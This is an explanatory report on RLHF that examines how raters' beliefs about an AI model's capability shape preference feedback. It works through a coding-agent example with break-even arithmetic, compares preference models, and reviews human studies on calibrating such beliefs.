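# Measuring and calibrating raters' beliefs about what an AI model can do before they give feedback

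## What raters judge and where beliefs about capability come in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its behaviour. These people are raters, also called labelers, annotators or evaluators in papers. Developers turned to the method because much of what people want from a model is hard to write down as a rule, while most people can compare two attempts and pick the better one. When raters have to judge an attempt before seeing its result, they must guess whether the model can complete the work. A wrong guess can train the model towards jobs it will do badly or away from jobs it could handle.

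### From a comparison to a changed model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the classic version of the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any piece of behaviour a single score. Finally, the language model produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This last step changes the language model's policy, which is its way of choosing actions.

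The arithmetic linking comparisons to scores is short. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Training the reward model lowers the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all comparisons, which widens the gap between the scores of the responses raters chose and those they rejected.

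Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It scores a response as β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability). The new probability is how likely the model in training is to give that response, and the starting probability is how likely a frozen copy of the starting model is to give it. The constant β controls the trade-off between following the preferences and staying close to the starting model. Putting this score into the formula above lets developers train the model directly on the comparisons.

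Either way, training uses very little of what the rater thought. Raters may mark their choice on a graded scale, such as the eight-point scale in an early Anthropic project, but Lambert notes that developers at Anthropic and elsewhere still reduced the mark to a win for one side. The record is the same whether a rater picked response A for its clear code or on a hunch that the model would finish what it had started.

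Programs and AI models now do some of this work alongside human raters. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correct answers automatically. AI judges also supply many preference comparisons. Lambert reports that in academic tests these do about as well as human comparisons, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive asset. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company still engages workers for "preference selection", though the passage on these workers does not break their work down by task.

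### A rewrite and a patch

Suppose a coding agent, a model that opens files, edits them and runs tests on its own, has a bug to fix. Raters compare two opening stretches of its work. In one, the agent begins a large rewrite of the faulty module. A finished rewrite is worth 10 and a botched one −10, in whatever units the developers care about. In the other, the agent applies a small patch that always works and is worth 4. The raters believe that the agent finishes rewrites 90% of the time. When the developers run it repeatedly, it finishes 60%. (The figures are invented.)

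If p is the chance of finishing, the rewrite is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, on average. At the raters' estimate of 90%, it is worth 8, twice the value of the patch, so they choose the rewrite. At the true 60%, it is worth 2, half the value of the patch. The two options break even at 70%. These raters have read the code correctly and want the right things, and their only mistake is overestimating the agent's chance of finishing the rewrite.

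Research on coding agents already uses comparisons like this, with AI models as the raters. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), a judge model compares two continuations of an agent's work from the same checkpoint. Its instructions are to use "only local observed evidence" and to declare a tie unless one branch shows better progress, which rules out guesses about the rest of the run. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), one of the judge's tasks is to read two runs that both failed their tests and pick the one whose behaviour, "if reinforced during training", would do more for future accuracy. This requires the judge to forecast the effect of training, not how a run would end. A human rater given neither instruction has to decide how much weight to give to what might happen later.

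### Putting the belief into numbers

A capability belief is the rater's estimate of how likely the model is to succeed at a stated task under stated conditions. The measured success rate is the share of repeated runs in which the model succeeds at that task under those conditions. The belief error is the capability belief minus the measured success rate, so in the example it is 90% − 60%, or +30 percentage points. A rater who estimated the agent's chance of success at 45% would have an error of −15 points but would still correctly pick the patch, because 45% and 60% are both below the break-even point.

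Standard training methods don't use such a number because they assume that raters judge only what happened in the stretch of behavior they are shown. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) challenged this assumption with a theory and an experiment on human raters.

A rater is calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies across many tasks. For example, if a rater gives the agent a 70% chance of fixing each of ten bugs and the agent fixes seven, the rater is calibrated on that set. If the agent had fixed only four, the rater would have been overconfident.

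Discrimination is a rater's ability to give higher probabilities to tasks the model passes than to tasks it fails. If the model passes five tasks out of ten, a rater who gave 80% to each of those five and 60% to each of the others has sorted the tasks perfectly. But the probabilities are badly off, because they average 70% and the true pass rate is 50%. Another rater who gave 50% to all ten tasks would be calibrated but have no discrimination.

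To choose between the rewrite and the patch, raters need to estimate the model's chance of success at each accurately, as well as rank them correctly. Raters who put the rewrite at 90% and the patch at 99% have the order right but still make the wrong choice because their estimates are off.

### What a capability belief is not

Trust involves more than a belief about capability. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) trace the most influential definition to a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. That willingness depends on the party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and only ability resembles a capability belief. A rater could expect the coding agent to succeed on 90% of rewrites and still not trust it because they suspect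 it hides its failures.

The parts of trust can also change separately. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) cites earlier work in which social cues in an interface changed how benevolent a system seemed without a matching change in how capable it seemed. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, found signs that letting a language model refine its plan raised people's trust without making them better at evaluating plans.

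All of this research concerns people who use AI rather than raters, but it is reason enough not to infer beliefs about capability from a trust questionnaire. Behaviour is no better a measure of these beliefs. Baltes and colleagues object to measuring trust by how often programmers accept generated code, since time pressure and the stakes of the task also affect acceptance, and many developers adopt assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Lee and See, whose model of trust in automation the same review describes, use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's real capabilities. In this report, the word always refers to probabilities and frequencies.

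A rater can also misjudge the work on the screen. The workshop abstract *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases among the causes. A rater who overlooks a fault in the patch's code has made this kind of mistake, and would have done so even with a perfect estimate of the agent's success rate. Help with reading code addresses this mistake, while information about the agent's record addresses a wrong estimate of its success rate.

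Raters can easily mistake a well-presented run for a successful one. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), human annotators judged 96 agent runs on 12 tasks. When they saw only the execution log, they gave runs that passed the official check an average progress score of 8.86 out of 10, and runs that failed it 7.88. The small gap may be partly justified, since a failed run can complete most of the task. Still, rating the log doesn't establish whether the agent finished the task.

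Raters also form beliefs about what the model did in a run they could not fully see. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this case to motivate a mathematical model of such beliefs. Similarly, a rater might assume that a coding agent ran the tests when the log omits that part. A second camera or a fuller log would settle these questions because the events have already happened, but neither could show whether an agent will finish a rewrite it has only begun.

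### When the belief matters most, and least

Beliefs about capability matter most when much of the outcome comes after the last thing the rater sees, so partial runs are the main case. The best measurements of how hard partial runs are to judge come from AI judges. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 502 forks from real runs in software engineering and machine-learning research. A fork is a point where the agent could go either of two ways and the later record shows which was better. They hid everything after the fork and asked 14 models to choose. Each question was asked twice, with the options in both orders, and a model had to be right both times to get credit, so random guessing would score 25%.

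The best model scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% on forks where a decisive fact was already visible beforehand, but only 21.0%, slightly below guessing, on forks where justifying the right choice took a completed check or further work. Letting two of the models reason for longer did not help. The forks were easy to judge in hindsight. Two human reviewers who saw summaries of how the runs ended agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of 172 clear judgments.

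These results apply only loosely to human raters. The benchmark tested whether models could predict which direction was better, but it leaves out something the coding agent's raters have to predict, which is whether this agent can follow a direction through. Pan and colleagues kept only forks whose outcomes clearly followed from the direction taken, which tends to exclude good directions that were badly executed, such as the rewrite.

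Long runs make that harder, because small failure rates compound. An agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 95% of the time completes about 60% of its runs. It gets through the first two steps without error 90% of the time, compared with 98% for an agent good enough to complete 90% of such runs. A rater who sees two correct opening steps therefore learns almost nothing about which of these agents is running, and has to rely on a prior impression.

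When raters see only a plan, they judge it before any of it has been carried out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using language-model agents for everyday tasks, raises the concern that plausible plans may mislead users about how execution will turn out. Some participants did not notice that the agent had chosen an itinerary that broke the task's requirements. That mistake is closer to misreading the output, because the conflict was visible. If a plan is sound but the agent cannot execute it, the reader cannot see the problem in the plan itself.

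Risk matters as much as length. If a failed rewrite were worth 0 instead of -10, attempting the rewrite would be worth 9 at the raters' believed success rate and 6 at the measured rate. Both beat the patch, so the same 30-point error would not change the choice. A wrong belief changes the preference only when it moves the estimated success rate past the point where the two options are worth the same. The penalty for failure puts that point at 70%, between the raters' 90% and the true 60%.

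Beliefs about capability don't matter, by contrast, when a rater can check a complete answer on the page. Someone who asked for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g can read it and see whether it does. The model has nothing left to do, so its success rate doesn't affect which of two finished poems is better. Much preference training is of this kind, since Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style. Finished agent runs are also easier to judge. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) used AI judges to label pairs of whole runs and two people to audit a sample. The auditors' agreement with each other ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

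A complete response only helps a rater who can check it. A long mathematical proof may include every step and still be too hard for the rater to check. The rater may then judge it by their general impression of how good the model is at proofs, rather than by reading the proof itself.

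## How a mistaken belief changes the feedback and the trained model

The coding agent's raters value the rewrite at 8 when it is worth 2, so they prefer it to a patch worth 4. They choose wrongly because they estimate the rewrite's chance of success at 0.9, which is above the break-even probability of 0.7, while the true rate of 0.6 is below it.

The break-even point can be worked out for any such choice. If success is worth w, failure costs f and the safe option is worth s, then the risky option is better when

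p > (s + f) / (w + f)

In the example, the break-even is 14/20, or 0.7. If a botched rewrite lost 30 instead of 10, the break-even would rise to 0.85. Raters who estimate 0.9 would still choose the rewrite, but they would lose 10 per bug instead of 2.

When raters wrongly choose the rewrite, the loss is (w + f) × (break-even probability − true success rate), which here is 20 × 0.1, or 2. Their estimate of the success rate affects whether they choose the rewrite but not the size of the loss, so a belief of 0.71 does as much harm as one of 0.99, and a belief of 0.69 does none.

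### From a wrong preference to a worse agent

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, so suppose their choices follow the formula that reward models use, under which the rewrite's 4-point lead means raters prefer its opening about 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the rewrite's opening about 4 points above the patch's, and reinforcement learning then pushes the agent towards rewrites. If the agent attempts a rewrite on each of the next 1,000 such bugs, it finishes 600 and botches 400, for a total value of 2,000. Patches would have produced a total of 4,000. Raters who knew the true success rate would have chosen the rewrite only 12% of the time, and the same training would have produced an agent that patches.

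Developers can't detect the mistaken belief from the comparisons alone. Other raters might know that the agent finishes only 60% of its rewrites but value clean code enough that a finished rewrite is worth 20 to them. They value the attempt at 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10, which is again 8, so they produce the same comparisons as the first group. A reward model trained on those comparisons can't separate optimism about the agent from a stronger preference for clean code.

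Hiring more raters helps only if their errors differ. When some overestimate the agent's abilities and others underestimate them, the average will be better than most of the individual guesses. But if all the raters formed their impression from the same impressive demonstration, they share the same error, and collecting more comparisons only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

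Underestimating the agent also does harm. Suppose the agent finishes 85% of rewrites, but the raters believe it finishes only 60%. They choose the patch and give up 7 − 4 = 3 points per bug. This mistake is probably harder to notice, because the patches all work and an agent trained to patch rarely attempts the rewrites that would prove the raters wrong.

### Three models of what raters judge

To learn from comparisons, developers have to assume a preference model, which is a rule for how raters choose between options. In the three preference models below, logistic(x) is the chance that a rater prefers an option with a lead of x points, calculated with the same formula that reward models use. A stretch of behaviour is a series of situations s and actions a, and the reward r is how much the rater values what happens at one step.

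The standard choice is partial return:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(sum of r over stretch 1 − sum of r over stretch 2)

The partial-return model counts only what happens inside the stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this can get obvious cases wrong. They describe one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The model favours the first car because the scrape reduces the second car's reward, while the coming crash lies outside the stretch. Most people would presumably favour the second car.

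Their alternative is regret. Let V\*(s) be the total future reward from situation s if the agent acts perfectly from there on, and Q\*(s, a) the total if it takes action a and then acts perfectly. The difference V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is what the action gives up compared with the best one available. Adding these differences over a stretch gives its regret, and

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(regret of stretch 2 − regret of stretch 1)

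A stretch containing only the best actions has a regret of zero. Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a gridworld, a simple board on which an agent moves from square to square, and found that regret predicted those preferences better than partial return did. This is direct evidence that people consider what could happen after the stretch they are shown. But the regret model depends on raters being able to recognise the best behaviour, and Knox and colleagues concede that this is less true of raters with less expertise.

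The belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues replaces the perfect agent with the agent that raters think they have. Let Q_B(s, a) be the total future reward a rater expects if the agent takes action a and then carries on as the rater believes it will. V_B(s) is the total the rater expects from situation s before the agent has chosen an action. In the same style as the regret model, the formula is

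P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(sum of [Q_B(s, a) − V_B(s)] over stretch 1 − the same sum over stretch 2)

If the rater thinks the agent is perfect, Q_B and V_B equal Q\* and V\*, and the formula becomes the regret model. So the regret model also assumes an extreme belief about the agent's capability.

The models differ sharply on the rewrite and the patch. Suppose all the reward comes at the end of the job, a perfect agent would finish every rewrite, and both openings start from the same situation, so that the V terms cancel.

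| Preference model | Value given to the rewrite | Value given to the patch | Chance that a rater picks the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 10 | 4 | 99.8% |
| Belief-based, believing 90% | 8 | 4 | 98% |
| Belief-based, believing 60% | 2 | 4 | 12% |

Under the partial return model, raters have no basis for choosing between the openings, because neither has earned any reward yet. Under the regret model, they choose the rewrite no matter how often the agent fails at it. Information about the agent can change the raters' choice only under the belief-based model.

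For finished work, the choice between the regret and partial return models sometimes doesn't matter, because they give identical predictions when two runs start from the same situation, reach their end and involve no chance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which is about teaching raters to follow one of these models, notes the same case.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), a later proposal, also accounts for raters' beliefs. It scores a stretch of behaviour by the reward inside it plus the rater's estimate of what the current policy will earn from the last step onwards. Assmus, Zhang and Ying object to the regret model because raters may not know what optimal behaviour would be; their own model only requires raters to extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching. This is fairly easy for a short clip of a robot, but it is the hard part of rating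 an agent two steps into a long rewrite.

### Which belief raters should hold

Raters who want accurate beliefs need to know which version of the agent those beliefs should describe. Dandekar and colleagues base the ideal belief on the best policy that this particular training can reach. Perfect play is the wrong standard because the agent may never achieve it, and current performance can also be wrong because training is meant to change it.

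Suppose the agent finishes 60% of rewrites today and would finish 85% after training. At 85%, a rewrite is worth 7 and is the better choice, so the "overconfident" raters who assume 90% choose correctly. Raters who rely on today's measured success rate would steer the agent away from a job it could have learned. But if training could raise the rate only to 65%, a rewrite would be worth 3 and the patch would be the better choice.

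The measured success rate therefore approximates a number nobody can observe before training ends. The approximation is good when training will mostly change which jobs the agent attempts, but poor when training will also make the agent much better at them. Dandekar and colleagues' advice to show raters the agent's current behaviour relies on the same approximation.

Other researchers take the current policy as the reference point. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed an algorithm for trainers who score each action by how much better or worse it is than what the learner usually does. The ideal score is Q(s, a) − V(s), with both values computed for the learner's current policy. They show that learning from such scores converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Similarly, Assmus and colleagues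 prove that if raters judge the future by the current policy, comparing short stretches of behavior pushes training in the same direction as the full objective would.

These answers suit different ways of collecting feedback. When developers gather new judgments after every small update, raters need only be right about the present agent, because they can revise their view before the next round. When developers collect one large batch and train on it to the end, raters have to predict what the agent will be able to do later in training. However, training in small steps can get stuck at a local optimum. If an agent finishes only 60% of its rewrites, the feedback steers it towards patches, and it may stop attempting rewrites before it has practised enough to finish 85% of them.

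### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. The return that the trained policy loses, compared with the best reachable policy, is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts as 9 now. The δ measures how far the raters' believed values stray from the true values of the best reachable policy. For the argument below, take it to be the largest error raters make about the difference in value between two actions open to the agent at the same point. (Errors in single values can add up. If raters overrate one action by 3 and underrate the other by 3, they are 6 out on the difference.)

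The proof bounds the loss from each decision separately. Raters prefer the action they believe has the higher value, and training makes the agent take it. Suppose the best reachable policy would have taken a different action. The raters believe their choice is at least as good, and they misjudge the difference in value by at most δ, so the action they rejected can be better by at most δ.

The agent may make such a decision at every step, losing at most δ each time. Its total loss is the discounted sum of these losses, so it is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

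In the coding example there is only one decision, so γ can be set to 0. Assume that training can't raise the agent's success rate above 60%. The raters believe the rewrite is better by 4, but it is really worse by 2, so δ is 6. The limit on the loss is 6, and the actual loss is 2.

The loss stays under the limit because raters choose wrongly only when the break-even probability lies between the true rate and the rate they believe. The distance from the true rate to the break-even probability therefore can't exceed the distance from the true rate to the believed rate. Multiplying these distances by 20 gives the loss of 2 and the δ of 6, respectively. If the patch were worth 7.9, the loss would nearly reach the limit, because raters would still choose the rewrite, which they value at 8, and would lose 5.9.

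Over many decisions, the gap between the limit and the actual loss can become very large. If the agent faced an endless series of these bugs with γ at 0.99, the limit would be 600 and the loss 200.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a more accurate belief produces a better agent. Suppose a briefing lowers the raters' belief from 90% to 80%. The limit falls from 6 to 4, but they still choose the rewrite and lose 2. A second briefing that lowered their belief from 80% to 69% would remove the whole loss. Anyone trying to correct raters' beliefs should calculate the break-even probability before deciding how much correction is enough.

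The result depends on strong assumptions. The policy has to be tabular, storing a separate choice for every situation, so that a comparison about one bug changes nothing elsewhere. A language model shares its parameters across all situations, so a preference for rewriting one module can lead it to rewrite everything. Preferences also have to be noiseless, which means raters always pick the option they value more. Dandekar and colleagues derive a separate limit for noisy preferences. Zero loss is guaranteed only if the values raters believe in match the true values of the best reachable policy, so raters need to know what each outcome is worth as well as how likely it is.

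Assmus and colleagues work out how the length of a stretch changes the damage. They assume that a rater's estimate of the future is wrong by at most ν, and that raters can watch N steps of behaviour in total, cut into stretches of L steps. With probability 1 − q, the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/q) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The second term is the raters' misjudgment, and it shrinks as stretches get longer. With γ at 0.99, about 96% of it remains for stretches of 5 steps, 61% for 50 steps and 14% for 200. The first term grows with length because the same viewing time covers fewer stretches, so an intermediate length is best.

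This shrinking comes from discounting, so it helps little with a coding job whose value all arrives at the end and is not discounted. For such a job, a longer stretch helps because raters have less of the job left to guess about.

### Tests with simulated raters

Experimenters can use a program to simulate a rater with any belief about an agent's abilities, then train one policy per belief and compare the results. Dandekar and colleagues did this in a gridworld and found that it is often a mistake for raters to assume the agent is perfect.

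A hypothetical example shows how that assumption can hurt. An agent can reach its goal in 4 steps along a cliff edge or in 8 steps by a safe path. It loses 1 point for each step and another 20 if it falls, which ends the run. A perfect agent should take the edge. An agent that falls on 2% of its steps along the edge should take it too, because it loses only about 5.4 points on average. But an agent that falls on 20% of those steps should take the safe path, because it loses about 14.8 points on average along the edge and only 8 on the safe path. Raters who assume a perfect agent recommend the edge to all three, which is bad advice only for the third.

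In the gridworld results, the accurate belief did not produce the best policy at a noise level of 0.1. The theory allows for this exception. A belief changes a choice only when it crosses a break-even point, so different beliefs often lead to the same choices, and small differences between the trained policies may then be luck. Still, the simulation doesn't support the claim that accurate beliefs always train the best agent.

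Assmus and colleagues ran larger simulations, but we can learn less about mistaken beliefs from these than from their theory. In one, they trained a simulated running robot on stretches of 5 to 40 steps, with six different viewing budgets and 4,000 repetitions. The best stretch length rose with the viewing budget, as their formula predicts. But their simulated raters estimated future value from what actually happened in the rest of the run. Such raters are sometimes misled by a lucky or unlucky run, but unlike the coding agent's raters, they are never consistently overoptimistic.

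In their other experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. A program scored sentences for toxicity and selected the less toxic of each pair. It did not predict what the model would write next, so beliefs about the model's capabilities did not affect the feedback.

### Do people's preferences change with their beliefs?

Dandekar and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) also ran the most direct human test so far, in which 259 people compared stretches of driving in a simulator. Beforehand, one group watched a single video of the agent driving safely, another watched a single video of it driving unsafely, and a comparison group watched neither. If beliefs about the driver don't affect preferences, the groups should give similar answers.

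The groups that had watched the safe and the unsafe video differed in their answers. If the choice of video had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance with probability p = 0.015. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This means that the answers of two people drawn at random, one from each group, are 31 percentage points more likely to differ in the direction of the overall effect than in the opposite direction. Without ties, the two probabilities would be about 65% and 35%.

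Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, but the study may have been too small to detect a difference. If people without a video fall halfway between the other two groups, each comparison with them involves an effect of only about 0.15. With the 46 people per group that the study analysed, a standard test would detect such an effect about one time in four, and detecting it reliably would take more than 200 per group. So the study can't show whether the safe video raised people's opinion of the driver, the unsafe video lowered it, or both. It also can't show whether raters who have seen nothing start out too optimistic or too pessimistic, which a developer would most want to know.

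The data filtering is more worrying. The analysis kept only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and its groups of 46 total 138 of the 259 recruits. Filtering answers after people have watched the videos can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, if unsafe driving makes people less sure of themselves, those who remain in that group are not typical of the people assigned to it. Ordinary preference data also includes many hesitant answers, and the effect on those could be smaller or larger.

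An unsafe video might also make people more cautious in general, so that they prefer gentler driving without changing their estimate of this driver's skill. Dandekar and colleagues did not train a model on the human answers, so the study shows that one short video can shift preferences but not whether the shift would make a trained agent better or worse.

An older experiment found a clearer effect with a different kind of feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to cross a board to a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

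After every step, workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the workers were judging the same first step. Workers with a bad dog gave that step 9.8 on average, those with an alright dog −18.3 and those with a good dog −10.8. The bad-dog group differed from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

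People gave the same action positive or negative feedback depending on what they believed about the learner. They seem to have been grading improvement. A detour is progress for a dog that used to walk on the green squares, but not for one that already avoided them.

This result does not carry over directly to preference comparisons. When two stretches start from the same situation, a rater who grades on improvement can still rank them correctly, because the learner's usual performance is the same for both and drops out of the comparison, as the V terms did in the table. The coding agent's raters have a different problem, because their belief makes only one option look better than it is.

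In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected emission tables that an AI system had already filled in. The accuracy of the AI's work on the first three screens made no difference to how they treated its work on the next seven. One explanation in the paper is that people arrive with a firm view of AI that a few examples can't shift. Among annotators who answered a survey, the half who liked AI least were more accurate overall because they left fewer of its errors uncorrected, but more than half of all the annotators skipped the survey.

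This seems to conflict with the driving study, in which one video was enough. One possible reason is that annotators can check an entry in a table, so they have less need for an opinion of the system that produced it, while someone watching part of a drive has to imagine the rest. Another is that three screens of ordinary work make less of an impression than a video of dangerous driving. Nobody has compared the two kinds of exposure on the same task, so both explanations are guesses.

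### Do better beliefs produce a better model?

A complete test would change raters' beliefs, collect their comparisons, train a model on those comparisons and measure how well it performs. Neither such a test for language models nor a replication of the driving study seems to have been published. The closest work is in robot teaching, where people give demonstrations instead of ratings.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, asked 87 online participants to teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught the task twice. The second time, the learner moved towards the bin it predicted before being shown the answer, so teachers could see what it had and hadn't learned.

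The study measured something close to belief error. Teachers rated how well the learner understood each rule, and Huang and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the learner's actual performance on that rule. They also gave different teachers different learners. One learner started with no bias, another started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, and a third could not take shape into account, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule.

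| Learner | Teachers' belief error when they could see its guesses | Learner's final performance |
|---|---|---|
| No leanings | Fell for both rules | No change |
| Leaning towards the nearest bin | No significant fall | Rose |
| Unable to use shape | Fell for the shape rule | Fell |

Better beliefs did not lead directly to better learners, since performance rose only for the learner about which teachers' beliefs had not measurably improved. Seeing that learner's wrong guesses led teachers to demonstrate more outer-ring objects, and this change in what they taught may have raised its performance without any change in their overall rating of it.

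Teachers whose learner couldn't use shape became much more accurate about its abilities, but only after giving it extra examples of a rule it could not learn. Their improved beliefs helped them know when to stop, but could not make the learner more capable.

Everyone taught first without seeing the guesses, so practice could explain part of any improvement, although participants had already completed a trial task and passed a quiz on the rules. Huang and colleagues then repeated the test in person with 17 students and a real robot that looked towards the bin it expected, using only the learner that favoured the nearest bin. Nine students worked out what the robot's gaze meant. In that group the robot learned better and belief error fell for one of the two rules, while the other students showed neither effect. A group of nine is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that information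 about a learner doesn't help people who don't understand what it means.

There is evidence that training a language model on preferences that are too difficult for it can harm the model, though this evidence doesn't involve raters' beliefs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked preference comparisons by difficulty, which they measured by training a model on half of a dataset and checking how badly it predicted the preferred responses in the other half. They then trained four language models by direct preference optimisation, with and without the hardest comparisons.

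All four did better without the hard comparisons, which lowered the win rate against a reference model by 9.4%. Wrong labels were not the main reason, because reversing the preference in the hardest 40% of comparisons did not fix the problem. The best share of data to keep also depended on model size. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%.

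This fits the idea that good feedback depends on what the model in training can achieve. Raters who overestimate the model might favour responses that only a stronger model could learn from. But Gao and colleagues did not measure what anyone believed about the models, and their comparisons were between finished responses. Their measure of difficulty also concerns learning a preference rather than carrying out a task. A model could easily learn that raters like ambitious rewrites and still get four in ten of them wrong.

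## What people tend to get wrong about AI capability

The raters in the rewrite example were 30 points too optimistic about the agent. Real people are less consistent, and the same person may expect too much of an AI system on one task and too little on the next. Experimenters have found several habits that lead to such mistakes, but most of their participants were members of the public recruited online, and none were rating a model's behaviour to train it. A developer can therefore use these studies to decide which errors to look for in raters, but not to predict how large those errors will be.

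### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can watch a model attempt everything, so people see it do a few things and guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly (the prior). The participant then saw a model's answer to a different question and estimated the chance for the first question again (the posterior). The posterior minus the prior shows how much that one answer changed the participant's belief.

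The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests, covering subjects from law to arithmetic. When the experimenters paired questions at random in a pilot, most answers did not change anyone's estimates. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and used it to pick more of those pairs over seven rounds. The resulting 18,972 judgments are good evidence of how people generalise but weak evidence of how often they do, because the experimenters deliberately chose pairs that were likely to have an effect.

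Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, the trained BERT could tell them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right. BERT would have had no pattern to learn unless people generalised in similar ways, so averaging over many raters may not remove their errors.

Wrong answers changed people's estimates more than right ones did. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate with a probability of 0.46, and a right answer with a probability of 0.32. For example, people who see a model get a simple question about colour wrong also come to doubt its chemistry, but a correct answer does little to raise their confidence in it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier research with similar findings,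 in which people who encountered a system's weaknesses early went on to underestimate it. It also reports that people tend to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something, without considering that it might succeed 60% of the time.

These habits can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. People may correctly give the first model only arithmetic. If they conclude that the second is good at all mathematics, they'll also give it single-variable calculus problems, and it will make more mistakes than the weaker model.

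Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models of the time. They gave each model a score for how well its answers matched people's expectations:

score = average of [y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)] ÷ average of [y + α × (1 − y)]

Here y is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the probability a person gives to a correct answer after seeing the model's answer to one other question. The weight α sets how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

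At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored best, with 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca scored worst, with 0.466. At 99% the order reversed, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379. When α is 99, the questions a model gets right hardly count, and the score mostly measures how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. People have more reason to be confident in a model that is usually right, and they extend some of that confidence to questions it will get wrong.

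The reversal is real but small. The scores imply that people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions they failed, with only a couple of points between them. These beliefs are also BERT's estimates of what people would think, since nobody watched all eight models. Newer models have replaced the ones in the ranking, but developers can expect the stronger reaction to errors in raters of any model, because it is a finding about people.

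### Expecting AI to struggle where people do

A teacher learns more about a pupil's ability from a failure on an easy problem than from a failure on a hard one. Suppose a strong pupil solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak pupil solves 80% and 20%. The weak pupil is four times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem (20% against 5%), but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%). Successes are more informative on hard problems, because the strong pupil is three times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one.

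Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people reason about AI in the same way, even though a problem that is hard for people may not be hard for a model. They write the difficulty that a person thinks a task has for an AI as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for the assumption that whatever is hard for people is also hard for an AI. The parameter λ represents how far a person projects, from 0 for someone who judges the AI entirely on its own record to 1 for someone who fully makes this assumption.

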